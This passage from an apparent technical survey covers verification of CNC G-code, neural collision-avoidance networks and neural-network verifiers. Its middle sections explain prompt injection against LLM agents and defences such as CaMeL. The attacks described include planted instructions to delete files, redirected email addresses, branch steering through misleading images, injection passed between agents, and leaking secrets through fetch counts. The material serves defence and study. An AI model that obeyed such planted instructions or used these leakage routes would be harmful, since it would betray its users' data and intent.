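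That example has no margin. With a margin of one cell, the first move would also need cell 4 to be clear. Cell 4 is stock, so the prover would reject the move. The program would have to end its fast approach at X 2 and cover the remaining distance at cutting speed.

The margin has to cover everything the logic leaves out, such as servo lag and tool bending. It also has to cover rounding, because the parser rounds coordinates down to whole cells and approximates a sloping line by one cell per step, not by every cell the line touches. The user chooses the margin, and the proof does not show that it is large enough. Lee's example uses a margin of 2 millimetres, and a tool-table error of that size, as in the groove example, would use up all of it.

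The prover can also reject safe moves. On some machines a G0 move isn't straight, so the parser reserves the box between the start and the end. The prover would reject a G0 from (0, 0) to (40, 40) if there were a clamp at (35, 5), even on a mill that moves in a straight line and would miss the clamp by 21 millimetres. Lee's description of the feedback as free of false positives is true only of the enlarged shapes in the model.

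Lee acknowledges that the number of cells could become a problem. A workspace 300 millimetres on each side has 27 million cells if each is a millimetre across, and 27 billion if each is a tenth of a millimetre across. The rules cover only G0 and G1 moves, so the groove's rounded corner would first have to be converted into short straight lines.

Lee's proposal leaves experimental validation to future work. It shows software reading the 139 surfaces of a NIST test part and gives sample error messages, but it has no figures for how often a model finds a safe path after receiving the conflict box. Lee expects the model to find one quickly. That is plausible when the tool can pass over a clamp, but nothing guarantees that the loop ends.

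Even a successful proof that a program is free of collisions wouldn't guarantee a correct part, since a program that never moves the tool is also free of collisions. If a clamp lay across the planned groove, a model that raised the tool, following the suggestion in Lee's sample error message, would produce a program that passes the proof but leaves part of the groove uncut. GLLM's path comparison wouldn't detect the missing cut, because the X and Y coordinates would be unchanged.

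The proof also assumes that the fixtures are where the design file puts them. If an operator mounts a clamp 10 millimetres to the left, the proof is still valid for the model of the workspace, but the real tool hits the clamp.

### A plan that an email cannot rewrite

Language models also write programs for office work. An agent is a language model that can use software tools, for example to search files or send email. Ordinary agents choose each action after reading the result of the last one, which makes them vulnerable to *prompt injection*. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In a mill, by contrast, the material being cut cannot add instructions to the G-code.

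Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL to prevent prompt injection (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into two language models, a privileged one that plans and a quarantined one that reads. Willison explains how CaMeL works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

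Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the budget. His address is in the meeting notes." The privileged model sees only this request, and turns it into a program in a restricted form of Python, such as:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
budget = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

An interpreter then runs the program line by line. The function `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model, which reads the notes but can't use any tools. Its answer goes into the variable `address`, and the privileged model never sees it.

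If the notes contain a planted instruction to delete the user's files, the interpreter won't delete them, however persuasive the instruction is, because the program has no line that deletes files and the notes can't add one. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity.

The quarantined model could still be tricked into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so the interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. A fixed rule checks these records, called capabilities, before each use of a tool. The rule for `send_email` might allow only trusted recipients. Since `address` came from notes that other people can edit, the interpreter would block the email or ask the user to approve it.

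A CaMeL program can contain branches, so text that the agent reads can still affect which steps run. But every step comes from a line in the program, as in the G-code program that probes for the centre of a hole.

### What the protection costs

The standard test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in a simulated workspace, bank, chat service and travel agency. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate as 67%.

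A newer test shows where tasks fail. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL and their own extension of it on the 97 tasks with no attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. CaMeL completed 49. In 22 tasks, both systems let the program run, but it didn't do what the user wanted. Both blocked another 17, although every request was harmless. For example, one rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids any payment whose amount comes from an untrusted source, which would also stop the agent from paying an ordinary bill.

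Asking the user to approve such cases helps only if the user pays attention. Debenedetti and colleagues warn of user fatigue, and Willison notes that even careful people may start approving everything. Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules for every tool.

The privileged model needs better documentation than an ordinary agent does, because it has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any. CaMeL also makes more model calls because it uses two models. Tallam and Miller, whose employer sells security, say this effectively doubles the number of calls. They also point out that a program can leak information without breaking a rule. If a secret is a number and the program fetches a web page that many times, anyone who can see the page's access log can learn the number by counting the fetches.

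Some loss of ability is deliberate. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper that recommends several designs of this kind, all of which limit an agent so that it can no longer take on arbitrary tasks.

### Checking the plan before it runs

A machine shop can run G-code through a simulator before cutting metal. Similarly, CaMeLoT turns an agent's program into a diagram of all the steps the program could take, and a model checker examines every route through the diagram before the agent uses any tool.

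This allows rules about the whole program, while each of CaMeL's rules applies to a single tool call. A security team, for example, might require that the agent get human approval before disconnecting a computer from the network, or that every incident ticket it opens later be resolved or passed on. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the model a description of the offending route and a request for a repair, much as Lee's prover would return a conflict box.

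Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty plans, each of which broke a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this gap because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. The other six depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. CaMeLoT therefore supplements CaMeL's checks rather than replacing them.

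### Screens and teams of agents

Planning everything in advance is harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. A click at a given point might log in or delete a file, depending on what is there, whereas `send_email` always sends an email. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

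On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, this design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It is also vulnerable to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. An attacker can't add steps to the plan but can use a misleading image to make the agent take the wrong branch. Rules about tools do little to prevent this, because a click has no fixed meaning for a rule to check.

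CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work in teams. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which one agent gives instructions to others, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. The first agent may include text planted in an untrusted document in its message to the second. The second treats the whole message as a request from its user, so the planted text reaches a privileged model. The researchers prove that any such team with an untrusted source of data can fail this way if its agents are flexible enough.

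The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. The interpreter blocks any outgoing instruction that depends on a tool's output.

They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo for teams, with 949 attack cases for each model in each set-up. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
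|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that succeeded against individually protected agents crossed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's rules about data for these tests, so the results show only the effect of fixing the plan in advance.

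On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. Adding the two channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. Better models seem to lose less performance when they have to plan in advance.

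### Rules written in prose

The most common way to constrain a language model is to tell it what to do. *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* reports a small test of how well this works. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a lathe program, a screenshot of the lathe's display and a prompt containing rules. One rule was that the program may start the spindle only if the collet, which grips the workpiece, is clamped. Another was that it may move an axis only if the machine has found that axis's reference position.

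There were 16 cases. At best, the model correctly judged in 12 of them whether the program was compatible with the state of the machine. It did better on the G-code alone, with up to 15 right. The main difficulty was reading the indicator lights. The model read the collet light correctly in 11 cases without worked examples in the prompt, and in only 5 with them. A newer model would probably do better. But a controller could get the same information from a sensor and apply the rule in one line:

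```
if spindle_start and not collet_clamped: stop()
```

This line works every time if the sensor is right. The rules in the researchers' prompt are input to the model, like the screenshot, so they make some answers more likely but don't rule any out. The researchers nevertheless describe these rules as hard-coded.

The same is true of the codes of conduct that AI companies publish. In September 2026 Microsoft released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its in-house models. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Among other things, it bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

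A company can train a model on examples that follow such a code, or include the text in the model's prompt. Training changes the weights and a prompt changes the input, but the network still computes its output as usual. The NIST interpreter returns an error when it reads a misspelt function, but no interpreter checks the network's output against the code in this way.

A company could add mechanisms that enforce some rules. For example, an operator can cut the power to a model's computers whether or not the model has learned to accept shutdown. The rule against hidden reasoning is harder to enforce, because nobody has a program that can reliably tell whether a model's written reasoning matches the computation behind its answer.

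Training can still be very effective. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that these were the benchmark's standard attacks, and that a large trial with attackers who adapted their methods found weaknesses in every leading model it tested. They also calculate that zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. That rate would be good against random errors, but Willison considers even 99% protection a failure against people who can keep trying until something works.

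Multi-CaMeL also scored zero out of 949, but there is a reason to expect this result whichever model is used. More than a third of the attacks had succeeded against GPT-4.1, yet with Multi-CaMeL it did as well as GPT-5.5.

Companies use prose anyway because it can cover situations that nobody thought to list. An interpreter can check that an email goes to a trusted address, but not that the email is tactful. CaMeL itself starts from a request in prose, and a language model has to work out what the user meant. If there are two budgets in the folder and the plan names last year's, the interpreter will send Bob the wrong one without breaking any rules.

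## ACAS Xu: neural networks in place of an inspectable table

An interpreter can't check whether an email is tactful, because nobody has listed the right answer for every email. For aircraft collision avoidance, engineers did build a table with an answer for each of 120 million situations. The table was too big for the onboard computers, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it.

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance family meant for unmanned aircraft. Collision avoidance is the last layer of protection in the air, after flight planning and air traffic control. TCAS, the system on today's airliners, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. ACAS X replaces those rules with a table of numbers, as Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

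### The table

ACAS Xu uses seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the own aircraft's heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the own aircraft's heading
- the own aircraft's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

Every second, the system issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no avoiding turn is needed. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees a second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees a second.

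The table divides each input into steps and stores a score for each advisory at every combination of steps. The designers calculated the scores with dynamic programming, working backwards in time from collisions. A collision carries a large penalty, and an alert or a change of direction carries a small one. The calculation averages over what might happen next, including random manoeuvres by the intruder and slow reactions by a pilot.

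Anyone can look up in the table what the system will do in a listed situation, and a computer can go through every entry. But the table holds five scores for each of 120 million situations, and those 600 million numbers take up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers thinned the table by a factor of 180. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) estimate in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that anything under 120 megabytes would fit on older certified hardware.

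### Forty-five small networks

Julian and colleagues first trained a single network to reproduce the scores. It was small enough but took 50 times as long as looking up the scores in the table, and the system may have to deal with 30 intruders within a second. They therefore trained 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the vertical time. Only one runs in any given situation.

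Each network takes the remaining five inputs and returns five scores. If the last advisory was "strong right" and the aircraft will lose their vertical separation in five seconds, the software runs the network for that pair of values. The resulting advisory helps determine which network runs a second later.

In the version that most later researchers have tested, each network has six layers of 50 neurons and 13,305 weights and constants. The networks together have 598,725, about a thousandth as many numbers as the table contains.

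In simulations of ten million encounters with realistic sensor noise, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.45 in 10,000 with the networks and 1.47 in 10,000 with the table. Julian and colleagues suggest that networks can beat the table because their outputs vary smoothly between its entries, whereas the table's software uses the nearest entry.

### Why a correct answer may not keep aircraft apart

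*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier for ReLU networks and used it to check ten properties of these 45 networks. One property is that "clear of conflict" won't have the best score if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the system's own aircraft. The verifier proved this for all 42 networks it applies to.

The property is open-loop and concerns a single output. In the inputs it covers, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and both aircraft are flying at close to 1,000 feet a second or faster. At those speeds they come within 500 feet of each other, the usual horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision, in less than 0.7 seconds. A strong turn moves the own aircraft about 12 feet sideways in that time. If the two are at the same altitude, the near collision will happen whatever the network's output is.

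The property also allows a turn in the wrong direction, and it doesn't cover the next advisory. Showing that the two aircraft stay apart requires a closed-loop proof, which tracks both of them second by second until they have passed each other.

Even a simple property can be the wrong one. Another of the ten required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. The verifier found violations in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers decided that this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so they kept the networks and gave up the property.

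### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the system keeps aircraft apart. To make the problem as easy for the system as they could, they assumed that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the own aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. Real conditions are much harder, but the system should at least be safe under these.

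Their method rounds the situation to a grid before running a network. It then works like this:

1. Divide all possible near collisions into small groups, each with a narrow range of positions, speeds and headings and a particular last advisory.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier if that advisory was in force.
3. Find the grid cells that cover those earlier positions. Run the networks on each cell, once for each advisory that might have come before, and keep only the cells where the output is the advisory assumed in step 2.
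4. Go back another second from the cells that remain, and continue until none are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, which is beyond the system's range.

If no cells are left, no encounter can end in that group of collisions. If the search traces back beyond the system's range, it has found a route from an ordinary starting position to a near collision.

The first grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet a second and 1.5 degrees. The number of groups was

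4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200

These factors are the squares needed to cover the collision zone, the ranges of own-aircraft and intruder speeds, the own-aircraft headings, the last advisories, and two vertical cases, in which the aircraft either stay at the same altitude throughout or start at different altitudes and converge.

A route found this way might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft missed each other, the method would halve the grid steps and search again. They prove that this process ends by either showing that the rounded system is safe or finding a real collision in the original one.

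It ended in real collisions, usually in less than a minute. In one of them, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way.

### The speeds at which the proof succeeded

Many of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran repeated the search with the own aircraft's speed limited to 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second. They also used a finer grid, with steps of 250 feet and 50 feet a second. The search covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors and found no route to a collision, so the rounded system was safe at those speeds under their assumptions. At 964 feet a second, just below that range, they found a collision in the original, unrounded system.

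The proof's speed range is of limited use because nearly all of it is above the limit in the standards for these systems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives that limit as a ground speed of 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet a second.

The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 feet a second, get 2,400 feet closer between checks. The collision zone is 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it without any check detecting this. Bak and Tran note that standard techniques could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

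A smaller doubt is about when the controller switches networks. *Reluplex* gives one of the nine vertical times as 40 seconds, but Bak and Tran give it as 50, and the controller switches networks accordingly in the encounters they print. If 40 is correct, their results for aircraft at different altitudes describe a slightly different controller from the one the designers trained. Encounters at the same altitude aren't affected, because they use only the five networks for a vertical time of zero.

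Bak and Tran's method can also prove safety at low speeds, if the speeds are fixed. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had proved a simplified system called HorizontalCAS safe by working forwards from the starting positions. This took 227 processor hours with the own aircraft at 200 feet a second and the intruder at 185. At the same two speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute. But the forward method has the advantage that it can allow for sensor errors and slow pilots.

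### What random simulation missed

Bak and Tran also ran 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in an early evaluation of the networks, and repeated this 100 times for each vertical case. They kept the ideal conditions and drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole operating range.

| | Random simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Same altitude: average collisions per 1.5 million encounters | 17.07 | Does not apply |
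| Same altitude: fastest own aircraft in a collision (ft/s) | 452 | 882 |
| Same altitude: slowest intruder in a collision (ft/s) | 928 | 390 |
| Converging altitudes: average collisions per 1.5 million encounters | 0.07 | Does not apply |
| Converging altitudes: fastest own aircraft in a collision (ft/s) | 343 | 964 |

About one in 88,000 encounters at the same altitude ended in a near collision. That rate is enough to show that the system is unsafe, so simulation under ideal conditions would have revealed the problem. The designers' simulations included sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders, which made it hard to tell whether the networks or the conditions caused a collision.

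For converging altitudes, the rate was about one in 21 million. A single batch of 1.5 million would most likely have found nothing.

Simulation would also have understated the range of speeds at which collisions can happen. After 150 million encounters at the same altitude, an engineer might have concluded that the system's own aircraft was safe above 500 feet a second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet a second.

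### A turn into the intruder's path

One of the collisions is worse than the others because the system caused it. The own aircraft is flying at 114 feet a second, about 125 kilometres an hour. An intruder is coming up from behind at 1,100 feet a second, at the same altitude and 61,462 feet away.

The own aircraft starts about 2,200 feet to the left of the intruder's path and is moving away from it at 33 feet a second. If both aircraft kept flying straight, they would pass about 4,260 feet apart, more than eight times the limit for a near collision.

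The advisory is "clear of conflict" for the first seven seconds, then changes to "weak right", which turns the aircraft back towards the intruder's path. The weak right turn continues for 47 seconds, followed by a mixture of strong and weak right turns. By the end, the own aircraft has turned almost 90 degrees, and the intruder is 253 feet away.

Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of such systems can hide this. It compares the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulations, so a system that prevents a hundred collisions and causes one scores very well.

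The paper doesn't report a test of the original table in the same encounter, so the wrong turn may already have been in the table, or compressing it into neural networks may have introduced it. On a mill, the first would correspond to a wrong program and the second to a controller that failed to follow a correct one.

In another collision, the likely cause is how the software represents the intruder's direction. The angle to the intruder runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so it jumps from one end of that range to the other when the intruder crosses the line directly behind the own aircraft. The advisory changed from "weak left" to "strong right" at exactly that moment. Christensen and colleagues suggest giving networks the sine and cosine of such angles instead, which don't jump, but they haven't tested this yet.

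### What rounding buys

A rounded network behaves like a table, because every situation in a grid cell gets the same answer. The computer can find that answer by running the network once per cell, so it doesn't have to calculate what each layer could do for a whole region of inputs, as most verifiers do. The method therefore works for a network of any size or type.

At the same altitude, the 500-foot grid has about 1.5 billion cells for each previous advisory, many more than the original table has entries. But nobody has to store them, because the network calculates each answer when needed, and the backward search visits only cells that could lead to a collision. This is feasible because each network has just five inputs, whereas a camera image has thousands.

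The proof applies to an aircraft only if its software does the same rounding. On the 250-foot grid, intruders 10,010 and 10,240 feet to the east are in the same cell and get the same answer. Without rounding, the network might turn left for one and right for the other, and the proof doesn't rule this out. Bak and Tran say that rounding usually makes a controller slightly worse, but they consider this acceptable because it lets them verify the controller. The prototype's table already rounded to the nearest entry.

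The collisions are more convincing because they occur even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. These ideal conditions also make the proof less convincing, since a system that avoids collisions under them may still fail when the intruder turns.

None of this shows that the ACAS X systems now accepted as international standards are unsafe. Bak and Tran tested a compressed early prototype. The accepted systems use a table, according to Katz and colleagues, who mention neural networks only as a subject of recent research. The software interpolates between table entries and, to allow for sensor errors, averages over the intruder's possible positions. Developers validated the systems with simulations and flight tests.

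### Keeping the table after all

The 45 networks remain a standard test case for verifiers, including in the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a method that puts no time limit on the encounter, and reports unsafe advisories in networks for a related system that tells aircraft to climb or descend instead of turn. Other researchers have looked for ways to shrink the original table without changing its outputs.

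*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) converts the tables into diagrams that reach each advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Where two branches lead to the same further questions, the diagram stores those questions only once. This saves a lot of space because large regions of the tables have the same advisory. Each of the five tables, one for each previous advisory, shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8. Together the diagrams take about 12 megabytes, a tenth of what Julian and colleagues thought older hardware could hold, and they give exactly the same answers as the original tables.

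The diagrams store only the best advisory, without the scores. The system needs the scores to handle several intruders at once, so the diagrams can replace the table only when there is a single intruder. The networks do return scores, which is an advantage over the diagrams.

Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the table's answer was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where the answer was a turn. Agreement was therefore poor in the situations that matter most, but the networks may have learned from a different version of the tables, which would make the comparison unfair. The tables Boniol and colleagues used have about 450 million entries in all, compared with 120 million in the one Julian and colleagues compressed.

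Four of the ten properties from *Reluplex* are false for at least one of the tables. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the properties should count as the correct description of the system. This conflicts with the earlier proofs less than it seems to. One of the four had already failed on most of the networks, and the verifier had run out of time on another property. A third requires the system to turn strongly right when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. It fails only when the previous advisory was a right turn, which the earlier proof didn't cover.

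Christensen and colleagues kept the networks and added a list of corrections. They ran each network on every entry of the table and stored the correct advisory wherever the network got it wrong. In use, the software rounds the situation to the nearest entry and runs the network only if that entry isn't in the list. The combination matches the table at every entry no matter how inaccurate the network is, though a less accurate network needs a longer list.

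For HorizontalCAS, the networks matched the table for 99.65% of entries, and the networks and list together took less than 5 megabytes. But HorizontalCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet a second, and each of its networks covers only 53,792 situations. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification would have about 1.2 billion for each network. They also guarantee only that the system follows the table, including any entry that turns the aircraft into an intruder's path.

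## What verifiers can prove about a network on its own

In 2017, verifiers took days to answer some questions about the ACAS Xu networks, and a few runs never finished. At the 2026 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, three tools answered all 186 questions about those networks correctly, each within a limit of just under two minutes. The competition also covered image classifiers, text classifiers and power-grid models, some of them thousands of times larger than the ACAS Xu networks. Most of its questions concern open-loop properties. Some concern a controller together with the machine it drives, but in those the network includes a model of the machine, so the tools still analyze only a network's arithmetic.

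### What a query contains

A query has an input region, a network and a condition that the output must meet. For example, the region might contain every picture that differs from a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph of a frog by at most one step out of 255 in each colour value. The condition is that the network gives "frog" the highest score.

The tool can report that the condition holds, report that it doesn't, or stop without a result. In the second case it must supply a counterexample, an input from the region that breaks the condition. It can't try every picture, because the photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can go up a step, go down a step or stay the same, the number of pictures has 1,466 digits.

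### Ranges, lines and splits

A toy network shows how verifiers avoid trying every input. It has one input, x, which goes to two neurons. Each computes ReLU(x), and the output is the first minus the second:

output = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The output is always 0. Suppose a verifier has to prove the weaker claim that the output stays between −0.1 and 0.1 for every x from 0 to 1.

The simplest method, interval bounds, passes a range of inputs through the network. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, or −1 and 1. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because the ranges don't record that both neurons received the same x. They allow for one neuron at 0 and the other at 1, which can't happen.

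Cutting the region in half tightens the bounds. The method now gives −0.5 to 0.5 both for x from 0 to 0.5 and for x from 0.5 to 1. Each halving of the input range halves the width of the bounds, so 16 pieces bring them to ±0.0625, which is tight enough to complete the proof. Cutting five inputs this finely would produce about a million pieces, and cutting 3,072 inputs would produce far too many to check.

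Linear bounds keep more information than a range. For each neuron, the verifier stores two straight lines, one that never rises above the neuron's output and one that never falls below it. For x from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) is x, so both lines are x. The verifier then computes the difference as x − x = 0 without splitting.

Lines are less exact when the region includes the ReLU's bend. For x from −1 to 1, the best upper line is (x + 1)/2. The lower line can be αx for any α from 0 to 1. The output is therefore at least

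αx − (x + 1)/2

With α at 0 or 1, the bound falls to −1 at one end of the region, which is no better than intervals, but with α at 1/2 it is −1/2 everywhere. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition, adjusts these slopes (the α in its name) to improve the bound, much as training adjusts weights to improve a score.

A bound of −1/2 still doesn't prove the condition, so the verifier splits the region at the bend. Below 0 both neurons give 0, and above 0 both give x. The lines are exact in each half and the output is 0 in both, so these two cases complete the proof. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, bounds the output, splits any undecided region, and bounds the pieces. The β in the tool's name refers to how it feeds each split ("this neuron's input is negative") back into the calculation of the lines. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands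 of pieces at once.

### Why no method is fast on every network

The verifier may have to split on every neuron whose bend lies inside the region, and n such neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so the number of cases in the worst case has 91 digits. Good bounds usually let the verifier finish after checking far fewer.

*Reluplex* showed that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and checking one takes a single run of the network. "Complete" means that every problem in NP can be rewritten as this one.

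SAT ReLU, one of the competition's benchmarks (sets of related queries), does this rewriting for a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle asks for a choice of true or false for each variable that satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can test that clause:

ReLU(c − a − b)

The neuron outputs 1 only if c is true and the clause's other two variables are false, which is the only combination that breaks the clause. The sum of these neurons over all the clauses is 0 exactly when the chosen values solve the puzzle. Each input x must also be kept at 0 or 1. The term ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) does this because it is 0 at both values and positive in between. A verifier that can determine whether any input makes the sum and all these terms zero has solved the puzzle.

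A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every problem in NP quickly. Whether any method can do that is the open question of P versus NP. But this concerns only the worst case. Four tools in the competition solved all 100 SAT ReLU queries, which have up to 100 variables.

### The 2026 results

The main part of the competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150, so one mistake cancelled 15 successes. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100. Ladner and colleagues give these totals:

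| Tool | Score | Conditions proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
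| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 queries, or 94%. Almost a third of the queries came from one benchmark of very small text classifiers, on which both leading tools had a perfect score. Without that benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 91%. It had also won the year before, against six other tools, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

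Vibecheck, a new tool, came close to winning. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and they describe it as "vibe-coded". SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal tool that looks for a counterexample and calculates linear bounds, but never splits a query into subproblems. It still solved 1,551 queries, so nearly half of the queries didn't need branch-and-bound.

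The last column mixes different kinds of failure. Agate's developer blames part of its poor result on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. That bug spoils a correct finding but doesn't certify anything false. A wrong "holds" verdict is much more serious, because somebody may rely on it.

### How large a network can be

One benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Its 18 queries allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole picture. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, and PyRAT proved 15. Another benchmark uses a drone controller whose network has only 275 parameters, but PyRAT proved none of that benchmark's 68 true queries.

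The likely reason is the size of the input region. If pixels can change only slightly, most neurons stay on one side of their bend and the lines are exact. The drone queries cover a range of positions and speeds, so many more neurons can switch. A parameter count is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can do. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, also shows this by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify, much as the toy network computes 0 in a needlessly complicated way.

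Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. One benchmark covers two small transformers that classify photographs. They have two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test photographs correctly. Even for these networks, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 queries when each colour value could change by up to one step in 255. Two other benchmarks include transformers in larger networks, but those networks have only four or five inputs. Today's language models have billions of parameters and many more layers.

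Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the queries (2,994 of 60,000) timed out, with rates for individual networks ranging from 1.3% to 14.3%.

Such training lowers accuracy. When the permitted change was two steps in 255, the better of two networks classified 66% of the images correctly with a proof that no permitted change would alter the answer. With eight steps, that figure was 35%, and the network misclassified more than 40% of the unaltered images.

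### Checking the verifier

On the benchmark with the two small transformers, ACT answered "holds" for all 200 queries. The winner did so for 123, and ACT came tenth overall. ACT received full marks because no other tool had found a counterexample. Its method may suit transformers unusually well, but an earlier case gives reason for suspicion. In 2023 the team behind another verifier, Marabou, also reported 100% on this benchmark, and the result was later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver, according to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024).

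Nobody knows the right answers to hard queries in advance. The organisers can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but they take "holds" on trust unless another tool refutes it. SobolBox earned points for answering "holds" 204 times, but it only samples the region and searches for the worst output, so those answers aren't proofs, as its developer acknowledges.

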